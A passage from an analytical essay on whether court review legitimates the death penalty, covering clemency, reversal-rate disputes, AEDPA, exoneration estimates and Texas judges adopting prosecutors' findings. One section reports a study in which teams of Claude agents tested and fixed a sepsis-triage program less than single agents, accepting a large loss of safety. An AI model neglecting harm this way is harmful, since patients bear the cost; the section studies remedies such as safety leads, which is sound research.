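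The Steikers think the Supreme Court's regulation of the death penalty caused much of this by making governors less worried about unjust sentences and giving them "comfort and cover" for refusing clemency once the courts had ruled. They add that the Court's involvement could have had the same effect in other ways. The Court had declared the penalty constitutional in principle. Courts were overturning so many death sentences that governors may not have wanted to add to the number. Capital cases had also become so expensive that sparing a prisoner looked like a waste of public money.

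Politics is the main rival explanation, and the Steikers accept that it mattered. In 1990, Florida's governor Bob Martinez ran advertisements boasting of the more than ninety death warrants he had signed. A candidate for governor of California appeared in an advertisement with a gas chamber in the background. Clemency in ordinary criminal cases has declined too, which suggests that harsher attitudes to crime contributed. Clemency in capital cases fell more sharply, but politics could explain that too, because sparing a murderer on death row is the most visible and politically risky kind of mercy. The Steikers trace part of the "tough on crime" politics to a backlash against the Court's 1972 decision, which makes the two explanations harder to separate.

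Trust in the courts alone does not easily explain the near-total collapse in clemency. Before 1972, governors granted clemency for several reasons, including a prisoner's reform on death row. Courts do not review that, since appeal judges cannot show mercy, as the *Caldwell* opinion explained. A governor who relied on the courts to find legal errors would still have had reason to spare prisoners who had changed, yet Texas has commuted only three death sentences in almost fifty years. Fear of voters explains this more easily. Earlier review by the courts probably mostly helped governors defend refusals they already had political reasons to make.

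### Whether the public is reassured

The Steikers argue that Supreme Court rulings on capital sentencing can reassure the public even though few people could name one, let alone say what it requires. Many Americans assume that the Constitution forbids whatever is seriously wrong, so the Court's approval carries some weight with them even if they have never read its reasons. Frequent reversals also gave the impression that courts rarely upheld death sentences. Only someone who read through thousands of cases could have judged whether the scrutiny was as thorough as it looked.

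That is plausible, and the review may even comfort people more if they don't know how limited it is. But this only explains how the public could be misled, and doesn't measure how many people were. Polls raise another difficulty. The historian Stuart Banner concluded from various polls that most Americans would still support the death penalty if one in ten prisoners sentenced to die were innocent, The New York Review of Books reported in the early 2000s. If he was right, most support did not depend on a belief that the courts catch nearly every wrongful conviction.

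People may well accept a tenth in a pollster's hypothetical but react differently to a named innocent man. The question was also about innocence, while much of the Court's regulation dealt with arbitrary sentencing. Even so, the finding weakens the claim that public support rests on false reassurance. There is considerably stronger evidence that procedure comforts jurors, who have to make the decision themselves.

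### Teams of AI agents

Jury interviews and clemency records are limited as evidence because nobody randomly assigned the jurors or governors to decide alone or with others. Researchers can do this with AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the two software tasks, each team had a project manager that divided up the work and eight coders that each built one part.

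One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up, with the single agent's choice as the standard.

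Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the second task, where a news recommender had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's result on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its result on the other.

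To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents, noticed the harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap in the sepsis task, but only 16% in the news task. The sepsis result fits diffusion of responsibility, though the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, and the model reading the transcripts knew how each run had turned out. Some of the agents' restraint was reasonable, since developers train them to stay within their instructions and each coder had a narrow assignment.

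The researchers then tried several remedies. Some teams had approval gates, where a coder could not finish its part until a reviewer approved it. The reviewer was a separate agent, another coder or the manager, and was sometimes told to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety.

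Two other remedies did better. One was a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The other was a document of safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table gives the average improvement in the safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison.

| Set-up | Sepsis task | News task |
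|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The combination was the most reliable remedy, although in the news task it closed only about two-thirds of the gap. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably worked by making them more cautious. Greater caution has a drawback in these tasks, because a program that treats every patient would score perfectly on safety but far exceed the budget.

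The safety lead differed from the reviewers in ways that could matter for approval gates generally. A reviewer judged one coder's part and could approve it or ask for changes, while the lead was responsible for the finished program and could fix it directly. In a third task, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims such as evading sanctions. A similar role, an ethics lead with authority over the team, raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent.

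## Appeals against death sentences before and after 1996

Before 1996, jurors had some reason to expect judges to correct a wrongful death sentence. *A Broken System* (Liebman, Fagan and West, 2000) found that courts overturned about two-thirds of the death sentences that went through every stage of review. James Liebman, a Columbia law professor, had defended prisoners against the death penalty. The researchers spent nine years tracing the 5,760 death sentences that American states imposed from 1973 to 1995. They recorded a "serious error" whenever a court threw out the conviction or the death sentence because of a mistake that had undermined the result or otherwise harmed the defendant.

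| Stage | Sentences reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Direct appeal | 4,578 | 1,885 (41%) |
| State post-conviction review | Unknown | At least 248 (10%) |
| Federal court | 599 | 237 (40%) |

The middle row is incomplete because state trial judges seldom publish these decisions. The researchers divided the 248 reversals they knew of by all the sentences that had survived direct appeal in the 28 states where at least one case had finished federal review. Some of those sentences were still awaiting a decision, so the 10% is a minimum.

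To combine the stages, take 100 death sentences. State courts overturn 41 on direct appeal, which leaves 59. In post-conviction review, they overturn another 10% of those, or about 6, which leaves 53. Federal judges then overturn 40% of the 53, or about 21, and 32 sentences survive. State courts have therefore overturned 47 and all courts together 68. As a formula:

1 − (0.59 × 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.68

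If every reversal corrected a genuine error, state judges caught 47 of at least 68 faulty sentences, or at most 69%. Federal judges rejected two in five of the sentences that state judges had upheld, though they may have applied a stricter standard rather than noticed more errors.

### What the courts found wrong

Very poor work by defence lawyers accounted for 37% of the state post-conviction reversals. Misconduct by police and prosecutors, mostly withholding evidence that would have helped the defendant, accounted for another 19%. Few of these errors were technicalities. *Death Matters* (Liebman, Fagan and West, 2000) points out that 76% of the reversals rested on legal grounds requiring a probability that the error had changed the outcome.

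The researchers also followed 301 cases after a state post-conviction court overturned the judgment. In 247 of them (82%), the defendant ended up with less than a death sentence, including 22 (7%) in which the courts found the defendant not guilty of the capital crime. The other 54 defendants were sentenced to death again.

A lighter outcome the second time doesn't prove that the first was wrong. Years had usually passed, witnesses may have died, and a prosecutor may have accepted a plea to spare the victim's family another trial. The researchers also had no retrial results for reversals on direct appeal, which made up about 80% of all reversals, yet they applied the 82% to all 68 reversals in their example of 100 sentences.

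Hoffmann objected that direct appeals might more often be decided on technical violations. West, Fagan and Liebman (2001), in *Look Who's Extrapolating*, replied that judges on direct appeal must also disregard harmless errors, and that he had offered no real examples of trivial reversals. This is a fair answer to his objection, but the retrial results for most reversals remain unknown.

### Disputes over the 68%

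The 68% is an estimate of the share of death sentences that would be overturned if courts at every stage kept overturning them at the rates of 1973 to 1995. It is not the share of any actual group of sentences that courts overturned, because only 599 sentences had completed federal review by 1995, while more than 1,800 had survived direct appeal and were still waiting for a later decision. Statisticians calculate life expectancy in a similar way, by combining one year's death rates at every age.

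Barry Latzer and James Cauthen, professors at John Jay College of Criminal Justice, thought the 68% figure was much too high. In *Another Recount* (2001), they preferred to divide the reversals at each stage by all the cases available for review, including those still waiting, which gave 52%. They calculated that 57% of the original death sentences still stood after retrials, rather than the 44% implied by the 68% figure. Hoffmann proposed about 40%, and some opponents of the death penalty gave figures well above 68%. All four figures can be reproduced from the 2,370 known reversals, and they differ mainly in how they treat unfinished cases.

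| Who used it | Calculation | Result | Treatment of unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of the penalty | 2,370 of 2,732 sentences that courts had overturned or fully reviewed | 87% | Leaves them out |
| Liebman and colleagues | Rates at each stage, combined | 68% | Assumes they will fare like decided cases |
| Latzer and Cauthen | 2,370 of 4,578 sentences with a decided direct appeal | 52% | Counts them as upheld after direct appeal |
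| Hoffmann | 2,370 of all 5,760 sentences | 41% | Counts them as upheld, even before any review |

West and colleagues called it absurd to assume that courts would uphold every remaining sentence when they had been overturning so many similar ones. Of the four figures, 68% is the most sensible description of how courts behaved before 1996, provided that the 599 sentences with a federal decision were typical.

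Latzer and Cauthen also objected that the 68% combines overturned convictions with overturned sentences. When a court throws out only the sentence, the defendant is still guilty of murder. Using a sample of 837 reversals from the 1990s, they put the reversal rate for convictions alone at about 27%. Liebman and colleagues replied that states settle the same questions at different points in a trial. A mistaken finding that a killing was first-degree murder could count as a conviction error in California but a sentencing error in Florida. In a quick search, they also found 40 reversals missing from Latzer and Cauthen's sample, 83% of them reversals of convictions.

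Fagan, Liebman and West (2000), in *Death is the Whole Ball Game*, argued that a case is no longer capital once a court overturns the death sentence, so the system has failed at its main purpose. *Death Matters* gives the example of a man who helps to kill an undercover police officer without knowing that the victim is an officer. If the jury never learns this, the state could execute him for a crime that does not legally qualify for the death penalty. That execution would be wrongful and irreversible, so sentencing errors belong in the count. But a headline about a 68% error rate could easily suggest that two-thirds of death row was innocent, which the study does not support.

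In *Serious Error with “Serious Error”*, VanGrack (2001) pointed out that the Supreme Court kept changing the rules during the study period, so some trials that had followed the law at the time still led to reversals. He added that the number of reversals depends on how willing judges are to reverse as well as how often trials go wrong.

Changes in the law during the 1970s cannot explain all of the reversals, because courts overturned more than half of the sentences they reviewed in 17 of the last 19 years of the study. A new rule can also expose a real problem. In *Mills v. Maryland* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected jury instructions that could have led jurors to ignore evidence for mercy unless all twelve agreed on it. Hoffmann imagined that 90 in 100 such cases would have ended the same way with proper instructions. But West and colleagues found that three-quarters of the prisoners who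 won on this ground in state post-conviction review later received a sentence less than death. They knew of only 14 reversals in Maryland at that stage for any reason, so the group was small.

VanGrack's point about willingness to reverse is stronger, and the differences between states support it. The combined rate ranged from 18% in Virginia to 91% in Mississippi. Virginia's trials may have been unusually good, or its judges may have tolerated more errors. But judges' attitudes don't fully explain the differences, because the same federal appeals court handled cases from Mississippi and Texas, and federal judges overturned 71% of the Mississippi sentences they reviewed and 26% of those from Texas.

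### What Congress changed in 1996

Even before 1996, a prisoner could prove an error at trial and still lose the appeal. In Senate testimony, Liebman (2002) described cases in which judges recognised that the evidence was weak and that a mistake had been made at trial, but upheld the verdict under strict rules because the defence had raised the claim too late or could not prove that the mistake had mattered.

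In 1996, Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act (AEDPA), partly to shorten the time between sentence and execution. Prisoners could still seek federal review, but they now usually had one year to file and very little chance of filing again. The bigger change was to the standard of review. Before AEDPA, federal judges mostly decided for themselves whether a state court had got the Constitution wrong. Now, if the state court has ruled on a claim, the prisoner must show more than that the ruling was wrong. It must have contradicted or unreasonably applied law that the Supreme Court had already clearly established, or rested on an unreasonable view of the facts.

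Before AEDPA, a federal judge who was fairly sure that a state court had wrongly excused a lawyer's failure to investigate could set the sentence aside. Now the judge must let it stand if "fairminded jurists could disagree" about the state court's answer, as the Supreme Court put it in *Harrington v. Richter* (2011). Federal judges must also presume that the state court's findings of fact are correct, even when prosecutors drafted them for a trial judge to sign. Prisoners still go through federal review, but it can now catch only fairly obvious errors.

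The requirement of clearly established law can stop a case before a judge considers how unfair the trial was. When Oklahoma tried Brenda Andrew for murdering her husband, prosecutors presented evidence about her affairs and her underwear. A federal appeals court rejected her challenge to this evidence because it thought the Supreme Court had never clearly established the rule she relied on. In *Andrew v. White* (2025), about two decades after her death sentence, the Supreme Court held that it had, and sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the state court's ruling had been reasonable.

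### How often prisoners won afterwards

The law professors David Dow and Eric Freedman examined federal petitions that death row prisoners filed between January 2000 and January 2007. About 12% succeeded, according to *Reversal Rates in Capital Cases in Texas, 2000–2020* (2020), compared with 40% in the earlier study. Replacing 40% with 12% in the three-stage calculation gives 1 − (0.59 × 0.90 × 0.88), or 53%. This is almost exactly the figure Latzer and Cauthen preferred, but the lower result reflects a lower chance of success in federal court and does not show that the trials were sounder than Liebman thought.

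Success rates varied widely by region. Fewer than 2% of prisoners won in the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Virginia, and fewer than 4% won in the Fifth, which includes Texas. About 35% won in the Ninth, which includes California. The judges all applied the same statute, so it evidently left them considerable freedom.

The Texas study covers the 282 people who arrived on the state's death row between 2000 and 2019, with results up to February 2020. It compares their success rate with the old national figure of about two-thirds. Texas's own earlier figures are a fairer comparison, since its courts overturned fewer sentences than average even then.

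| Stage in Texas | 1973–1995 | Arrivals from 2000 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct appeal | 31% | 5.7% (15 of 262) |
| State post-conviction review | At least 6% | 5.6% (12 of 214) |
| Federal court | 26% | 0.7% (1 of 151) |
| All stages combined | 52% | 12% |

The combined figure for the later period is calculated as before, as 1 − (0.943 × 0.944 × 0.993). Chance cannot account for the fall. At the earlier Texas rate, about 39 of the 151 prisoners would have won in federal court. The count of actual federal wins excludes one prisoner who had won there but whose case the full appeals court had agreed to rehear and had not yet decided. The state figures would be lower without two new national rules, which banned executing people with intellectual disabilities (2002) and people who were under 18 at the time of the crime (2005). Six of the 27 successes in state court depended on such limits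 on who can be sentenced to death.

### Why prisoners won less often

AEDPA limits what federal judges may do, so it cannot directly explain why the share of death sentences that Texas's own judges overturned on direct appeal fell from 31% to 6%. That fall contributed about as much to the drop in the combined Texas rate as the fall in federal court did. The combined rate would have dropped from 52% to about 36% if only the federal rate had fallen, and to about 34% if only the direct appeal rate had.

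Stricter limits on relief are the best explanation for the fall in success rates in federal court. Prisoners who filed between 2000 and 2007 had already spent years in state court, so many of their trials took place before AEDPA or soon after it. Trials could hardly have improved enough by then to cut the national success rate from 40% to 12%. If the catch rate in Texas had not dropped, the number of faulty sentences reaching federal judges there would have had to fall by about 97% to explain the change.

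The state post-conviction figures support the same conclusion. Prisoners raise many of the same complaints at this stage as in federal court, such as bad lawyers and hidden evidence. If trials had become much better, the success rate should have fallen sharply at both stages, but in state court it stayed at about 6%. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because the earlier 6% is a minimum. If the true rate was higher, success in state court did fall.

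Better trials more plausibly explain the fall in reversals on direct appeal, where judges look for legal errors in the trial record. By 2000, the Supreme Court had settled many of the rules it was still working out in the 1970s and 1980s, so trial judges had a better chance of following them. If VanGrack was right that changes in the law had inflated the earlier reversal rate, the rate should have dropped once the law settled.

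Texas judges may also have become less willing to reverse. The Supreme Court rejected the Texas court's reasoning in Bobby Moore's case in 2017, and reversed the Texas court again in 2019 after it reached the same conclusion. Something similar happened in *Smith v. Texas* in 2004 and 2007. *Reversal Rates in Capital Cases in Texas, 2000–2020* treats such rebukes as a sign that prisoners found it harder to enforce their rights, not that trials had improved. That may be right, but a few reversals are weak evidence about how the Texas court handled 262 appeals.

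Prosecutors may also have become more selective. New death sentences have fallen sharply since the 1990s, and the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that jurors are still rejecting them. If prosecutors seek death sentences only when the evidence is very strong, fewer mistakes will affect the outcome, and judges will have less reason to reverse. This could explain part of the recent fall in Texas, but it explains the national fall to 12% much less convincingly, because many of those prisoners were sentenced in the 1990s, when states were still imposing nearly 300 death sentences a year.

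It is therefore unclear why reversals on direct appeal fell. Determining how much of the fall came from better trials and how much from more lenient review would require an independent check of the trial records, like the Inspector General's audit of surveillance applications.

### Innocent people sentenced to death

Some serious errors come to light only after many rounds of review. Oklahoma had scheduled Richard Glossip's execution nine times before the Supreme Court ordered a new trial in February 2025. The state's attorney general had conceded that prosecutors let their main witness give false testimony to the jury. The case came to the justices directly from a state court, so AEDPA's rule of deference did not apply. The ruling did not establish that Glossip was innocent.

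The number of exonerations is a minimum for the number of innocent people sentenced to death. Exonerations averaged 3.03 a year from 1973 to 1999 and 4.29 a year from 2000 to 2020, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocence By the Numbers* (2019, since updated). Those averages add up to about 172 by the end of 2020. The Center's count reached 200 in 2024, partly because it had added older cases it had missed.

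Exonerations became more frequent while death row prisoners were winning less often in federal court. The increase does not show that review became better at finding innocent people, because death row also grew from 635 prisoners in 1979 to 3,752 in 1999, DNA testing became available, and exonerations often come a decade or more after trial.

Dividing exonerations by death sentences would understate the share of those sentenced who are innocent, because many prisoners leave death row before anyone could prove their innocence. Some die or are executed, and many more are resentenced to life imprisonment, after which lawyers and courts usually give their cases much less attention. Samuel Gross, Barbara O'Brien and colleagues tried to correct for this in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (2014). Of 7,482 people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004,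 117 had been exonerated, or 1.6%.

The researchers used survival analysis, a method from medical research for studies in which some patients drop out before their outcomes are known. It calculates the rate at each point in time using only the people still under observation. Suppose 1,000 people arrive on death row and 10 of them, or 1%, are exonerated within ten years. Another 490 then leave for other reasons. Of the 500 who remain, 10, or 2%, are exonerated in the next ten years. The simple count is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%, but the survival estimate is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3%. This is an estimate of the share of the original 1,000 who would have been exonerated if they had all stayed on death row.

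Gross and colleagues estimated that at least 4.1% of the real prisoners sentenced to death, or about one in 25, were innocent. Their method assumes that prisoners who left death row would have been exonerated at the same rate as those who stayed, which could be wrong in either direction. Courts and governors may look harder for innocence just before an execution, which would leave fewer innocent people among the executed. But doubts about guilt can also lead a court to reduce a sentence, which would leave more innocent people among the prisoners serving life. Gross and colleagues considered their estimate conservative, partly because some innocent prisoners would never prove their innocence, however long they stayed on death row.

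The 4.1% is an estimate of wrongful death sentences, not wrongful executions. Gross and colleagues concluded that most innocent people sentenced to death are neither executed nor exonerated, but spend the rest of their lives in prison. Responding for the Innocence Project to the recent commutation of death sentences in California, Swarns (2026) wrote in *Statement From Executive Director Christina Swarns on the Commutation of Death Sentences* that the death penalty "carries a risk no system can remedy: executing an innocent person". Commutation removes that risk for the prisoners it covers, but may also reduce the chance that anyone will discover which of them are innocent.

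## Harris County judges who signed the prosecutors' findings

Court files sometimes show how carefully judges examined the cases they upheld, which reversal rates cannot. *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings* (Steiker, Marcus and Posel, 2018) is based on a search of the files of state post-conviction reviews in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston and accounts for more executions than any state except Texas. Jordan Steiker helped develop the idea of legitimation, and James Marcus represents one of the prisoners in the article, so neither is neutral. But much of the evidence comes from comparing two versions of the same document, which leaves little room for interpretation.

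### What Texas law requires

A Texas law passed in 1995, Article 11.071 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, sets out the steps. The prisoner applies to the court that imposed the sentence, and the prosecutors answer. Within 20 days, the judge must decide whether the two sides disagree about any facts that matter. If they do, the judge must list the disputed facts and choose how to resolve them, such as through sworn statements or a hearing with live witnesses.

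Suppose a prisoner claims that his trial lawyer never looked for evidence of childhood abuse, and the lawyer swears that leaving it out was a strategy. At a hearing, the prisoner's new lawyers can question the trial lawyer, and the judge can decide whom to believe.

Both sides also submit proposed findings, which are numbered statements of what happened and what the law requires. The judge must consider them, make written findings and send the case, usually with a recommendation, to the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court. Only that court can grant relief, but it largely relies on the trial judge for the facts.

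### What the judges signed

Steiker and colleagues identified 199 sets of findings with enough paperwork to compare the court's version with the prosecutors' draft. The prosecutors had opposed relief in 191 of them.

| What the judge did | Sets of findings |
|---|---|
| Signed the prosecutors' draft without changing its heading | 167 |
| Adopted the same text with a new title or order | 16 |
| Recommended denying relief, in original findings | 2 |
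| Recommended relief | 6 |

Judges adopted the prosecutors' text word for word in 183 of 191 sets of findings, or 96%. They adopted 20,261 of the 21,275 individual findings proposed, or 95%. Judges hardly ever edited a draft, and virtually all of the 1,014 findings they did not adopt must have come from the other eight sets. Of the 40 judges whose full record the researchers could establish, 34 had adopted every finding that prosecutors proposed to them. One of them, Michael McSpadden, adopted 1,109 findings in nine proceedings.

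A judge can read a draft carefully and agree with all of it, but some judges left themselves little time to do so. In one case, prosecutors filed 105 findings on 18 March 2008 and the judge signed them the next day. In another, the judge signed 169 findings on the day they were filed, although the record included a four-day hearing. Some judges may have had longer to read than these dates suggest, because prosecutors sometimes gave them a copy privately, apparently without the prisoner's lawyers knowing. On one draft, the researchers found a prosecutor's sticky note asking a clerk not to send it up because "I will give judge a copy".

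Other details are harder to explain. One judge signed findings in a colleague's case ten days before the prisoner's lawyers filed theirs. She later withdrew her order as "signed in error", but by then the colleague had signed an identical copy. Another judge signed 38 findings and added by hand, "I think I've previously signed this". McSpadden signed a document with numbering mistakes on its last page, just above the signature line. Such slips resemble the planted errors in a controlled test, because anyone reading the page could have noticed them. They help show whether judges read closely, but not whether they would have caught a false statement about the evidence.

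The researchers could confirm a live hearing in only 25 of the 191 proceedings, or 13%. The records are incomplete, so the true number may be somewhat higher. An earlier study by the Texas Defender Service, *Lethal Indifference* (2002), found hearings in 22% of the cases it reviewed across the state.

### Steven Butler's two reviews

UPI (2022) reported that a Harris County jury sentenced Steven Butler to death in 1988 for shooting Velma Clemons while robbing the dry cleaner's where she worked. Butler later argued that the 2002 ban on executing people with intellectual disabilities covered him. The psychologist George Denkowski testified for the state, although his own test had measured Butler's IQ at 69, about the level at which psychologists consider diagnosing intellectual disability. The trial judge adopted the prosecutors' findings, which relied heavily on Denkowski, and the Court of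 Criminal Appeals denied relief in 2007.

In April 2011, the state's licensing board reprimanded Denkowski, who agreed to stop evaluating defendants for intellectual disability in criminal cases. The Court of Criminal Appeals sent Butler's case back so that the trial judge could reconsider. Butler's lawyers offered new sworn statements and asked for a hearing. The judge refused to reconsider, requested new findings only from the prosecutors and signed them unchanged. The new findings still cited Denkowski's sworn statement, but at least 19 of them no longer called it "credible". In *Ex parte Steven Anthony Butler* (2012), the Court of Criminal Appeals again denied relief, citing the judge's findings and "our own review". Two of its judges dissented, partly because of how the trial judge had produced the findings.

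Butler applied again after the US Supreme Court twice rejected Texas's approach to intellectual disability. The state's new expert concluded in September 2021 that Butler was intellectually disabled. The two sides submitted agreed findings, and the trial judge signed them within two weeks of the expert's report. In *Ex parte Steven Anthony Butler* (2022), the Court of Criminal Appeals changed his sentence to life imprisonment.

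The law changed between 2012 and 2021, so the 2012 denial was not necessarily wrong by the standards Texas applied then. But both times the trial court signed the findings the prosecutors supported, and Butler won only after they agreed with him.

### How later courts treated the findings

The Court of Criminal Appeals gives "almost total deference" to a trial judge's findings about past events. *Lethal Indifference* found that the court adopted the trial court's findings in 92% of cases, and the appeals court's orders are often two pages long with no discussion of the evidence. Under the 1996 law, federal judges must then presume the findings are correct. After three levels of review, the lawyers on each side may be the only people who have worked through the disputed facts.

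Anthony Medina's case shows how an error can survive all three. A jury sentenced him to death for a drive-by shooting that killed two children in 1996. He later claimed that his lawyers had barely investigated and had not even obtained records of his good behaviour in jail. His lead lawyer swore that this was deliberate, because such evidence seldom impresses juries. But according to the trial transcript, he had tried to argue to the jury that Medina had behaved well in jail, and prosecutors had stopped him because he had no evidence for it. The sworn statement and the prosecutors' draft findings also contained the same misspelling of the other lawyer's name, which suggests that a prosecutor wrote both. The judge signed all 254 of the prosecutors' findings and conclusions, which called the statement "credible" and repeatedly relied on it.

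Medina argued in federal court that the court should not defer to findings the state judge had not made. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Schepers and Marcus, 2025) reports that a district judge rejected this argument in a 2023 footnote because the 1996 law requires deference whatever the quality of the state court's review. The federal appeals court for the region agreed in 2024. So if the findings are a formality, they make the later federal check weaker than it would be without them.

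The Court of Criminal Appeals has been less deferential when trial judges side with prisoners. It rejected at least three of the six recommendations of relief in the study. In Eric Cathey's case, one of the three, the judge had held a five-day hearing and signed the prisoner's proposed findings on her last day in office. The appeals court remarked on that timing, although it had accepted findings against prisoners that other departing judges signed in their final days. In Bobby Moore's case, another of the three, the US Supreme Court reversed the appeals court twice. The Texas Tribune's *Bobby Moore's death sentence is changed to life in prison* (2019) reported that Moore then received a life sentence with the support of Harris County's district attorney.

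Other prisoners were executed after a judge adopted the prosecutors' findings. In November 2017, the Court of Criminal Appeals halted the execution of Juan Castillo, from Bexar County, and told the trial court to resolve his claim that a prison informant had lied. Two days later, prosecutors filed proposed findings, and the next day the judge adopted them without waiting for a response from Castillo's lawyers. Texas executed him in May 2018, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Rubberstamping*.

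Steiker and colleagues argue that such reviews also make executions seem legitimate, because prosecutors and newspapers describe the many layers of review before each one. That is plausible, but the researchers did not measure what the public believed.

### Why judges signed

Steiker and colleagues blame several features of the system for judges signing the prosecutors' findings. Harris County's trial judges have no law clerks to help them write long opinions, and the county sent more than 50 people to death row between 1999 and 2003. The review takes place in the court that convicted the prisoner, so judges often have to decide whether a trial they ran was fair. They also face partisan elections, in which an opponent can attack them for ruling in a murderer's favor. At least 37 of the 47 judges who signed findings had worked for the county's prosecutors. Higher courts also accepted the findings,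 so judges had little reason to do more work.

Lack of time explains why a judge would sign somebody else's draft, but not why it was nearly always the prosecutors' draft. Harris County's caseload is probably not the main cause either, because *Lethal Indifference* found that judges across Texas adopted all of the prosecutors' findings in about 90% of cases, and most Texas counties have far fewer capital cases. Judges may be reluctant to find fault with their own trials, since those who had not presided at the trial recommended relief much more often, but this is weak evidence because there were only six such recommendations. The lack of consequences seems to best explain why the practice lasted so long, because the Court of Criminal Appeals could have sent the findings back at any time.

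The practice may also lower the quality of the claims judges see. Lawyers who expect the judge to sign the prosecutors' draft have less reason to investigate, and weak applications then confirm the judge's low expectations.

### Whether the prosecutors were usually right

The best defence of these judges is that most prisoners had weak claims and the prosecutors described those claims accurately. Prisoners rarely win at this stage, even in courts with a better reputation, so a judge who read every page would still have denied most applications. It is also common for the winning side to draft a judge's findings. Representing Texas in Medina's case, Paxton, Webster and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Respondent's Brief in Opposition to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that both sides had submitted drafts. They argued that typing errors did not prove that the judge had ignored the evidence,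 and that the Court of Criminal Appeals had reviewed the record itself.

The Marshall Project's *Letting Prosecutors Write the Law* (2016) describes the ordinary practice, in which judges announce a ruling in open court and then ask a lawyer to write it up in a brief order. Harris County judges instead signed long documents written by prosecutors that settled disputed facts, in some cases before the defense had filed its version.

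It is also hard to believe that judges agreed with every finding, because the average set contained 111. If a careful judge disagreed with only one finding in 100, the chance of an average set going unchanged would be 0.99 to the 111th power, or about 33%. For 96% of sets to go unchanged, the judge would have to disagree with only about one finding in 2,700. This calculation overstates the problem somewhat, because many findings are uncontroversial and disagreements tend to cluster in the same cases. Even so, prosecutors were writing as advocates, and they are very unlikely to have been right so consistently.

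Some of the findings were wrong on central questions. Martin Draughon, who killed a man while fleeing a robbery, said he had fired above the crowd without meaning to hurt anyone. His trial lawyers called no ballistics expert, but in post-conviction review he produced one who thought the bullet had hit something else before it hit the victim. The judge held no hearing and signed findings that rejected this evidence. A federal court later held a hearing, where the evidence contradicted those findings, and granted relief even under the deferential standard. The appeals court upheld that decision in 2005.

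The researchers chose Draughon's case as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often signed findings were wrong. Nobody has reinvestigated all 191 cases. The adoption rate alone isn't enough to work out what share of errors the judges caught, and the same is true of approval rates for coding agents, whose users approve nearly every request. The study is strong evidence that many judges checked very little, but it doesn't establish how many prisoners would have won with a proper review.

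### Doyle Hamm in Alabama

Alabama judges have done much the same. Doyle Hamm was sentenced to death in 1987 for killing a motel clerk, Patrick Cunningham, after a 19-minute sentencing defence. Cohen (2016) reports in *The Death Penalty Case Where Prosecutors Wrote the Judge’s ‘Opinion’* that jurors never heard about Hamm's long history of seizures and head injuries, or school records describing his intellectual difficulties.

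Unlike most of the Harris County prisoners, Hamm got a hearing, where his new lawyers presented this evidence. On Friday 3 December 1999, the state's attorney general filed an 89-page "Proposed Memorandum Opinion". The judge signed it the following Monday without removing the word "Proposed", and every later court deferred to it, according to Columbia Law School's *Background*, a page on a site about Hamm's case. The quick signature is less damning than it looks, because the judge could have formed a view at the hearing, before the draft arrived. But the opinion dismissed the new evidence as "cumulative", meaning it repeated what the jury already knew, when the jury had heard almost none of it.

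At a 2015 federal appeal hearing in Hamm's case, Judge Adalberto Jordan asked Alabama's lawyers whether they would be "hollering" if a judge had signed an opinion written by the defence. Jordan and his colleagues still ruled against Hamm. Alabama tried and failed to execute Hamm in February 2018, and he died in 2021.

Hamm's case was not unusual. Cohen cites a 2003 study which found that judges had denied relief in 17 of 20 recent Alabama capital cases by signing orders that prosecutors wrote. The Alabama Supreme Court did reject one such order in 2010, in Robert Ingram's case, but that order contained an error far more obvious than most. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Alabama High Court Criticizes Judges’ Common and Unfair Practice of Signing Orders* explains that the order relied on the judge's personal memories of the trial, although the judge who signed it had not presided there.

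### Remedies and later changes

Steiker and colleagues consider several remedies. The legislature could ban word-for-word adoption, but judges could comply by making small changes to the prosecutors' text, as they had already done in 16 sets of findings. The Court of Criminal Appeals could return copied findings and insist on independent ones. Federal judges could refuse to defer when there are strong signs of a cursory review, for example when a judge signed before the prisoner's lawyers had filed.

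The most surprising proposal is to abolish state post-conviction review in capital cases. Prisoners could then take their claims straight to federal court, where a judge could hold a hearing and decide the facts independently. The researchers think this would be better than the current system because claims would get more real checking, even with one safeguard removed.

None of these remedies had clearly been adopted by 2025. The passages of Article 11.071 that Schepers and Marcus quote that year still require trial judges to identify and resolve disputed facts. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Hamm's case in 2016 and that of Ray Freeney, a Harris County prisoner, in 2019. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Freeney's judge had adopted 204 proposed findings the day after receiving them.

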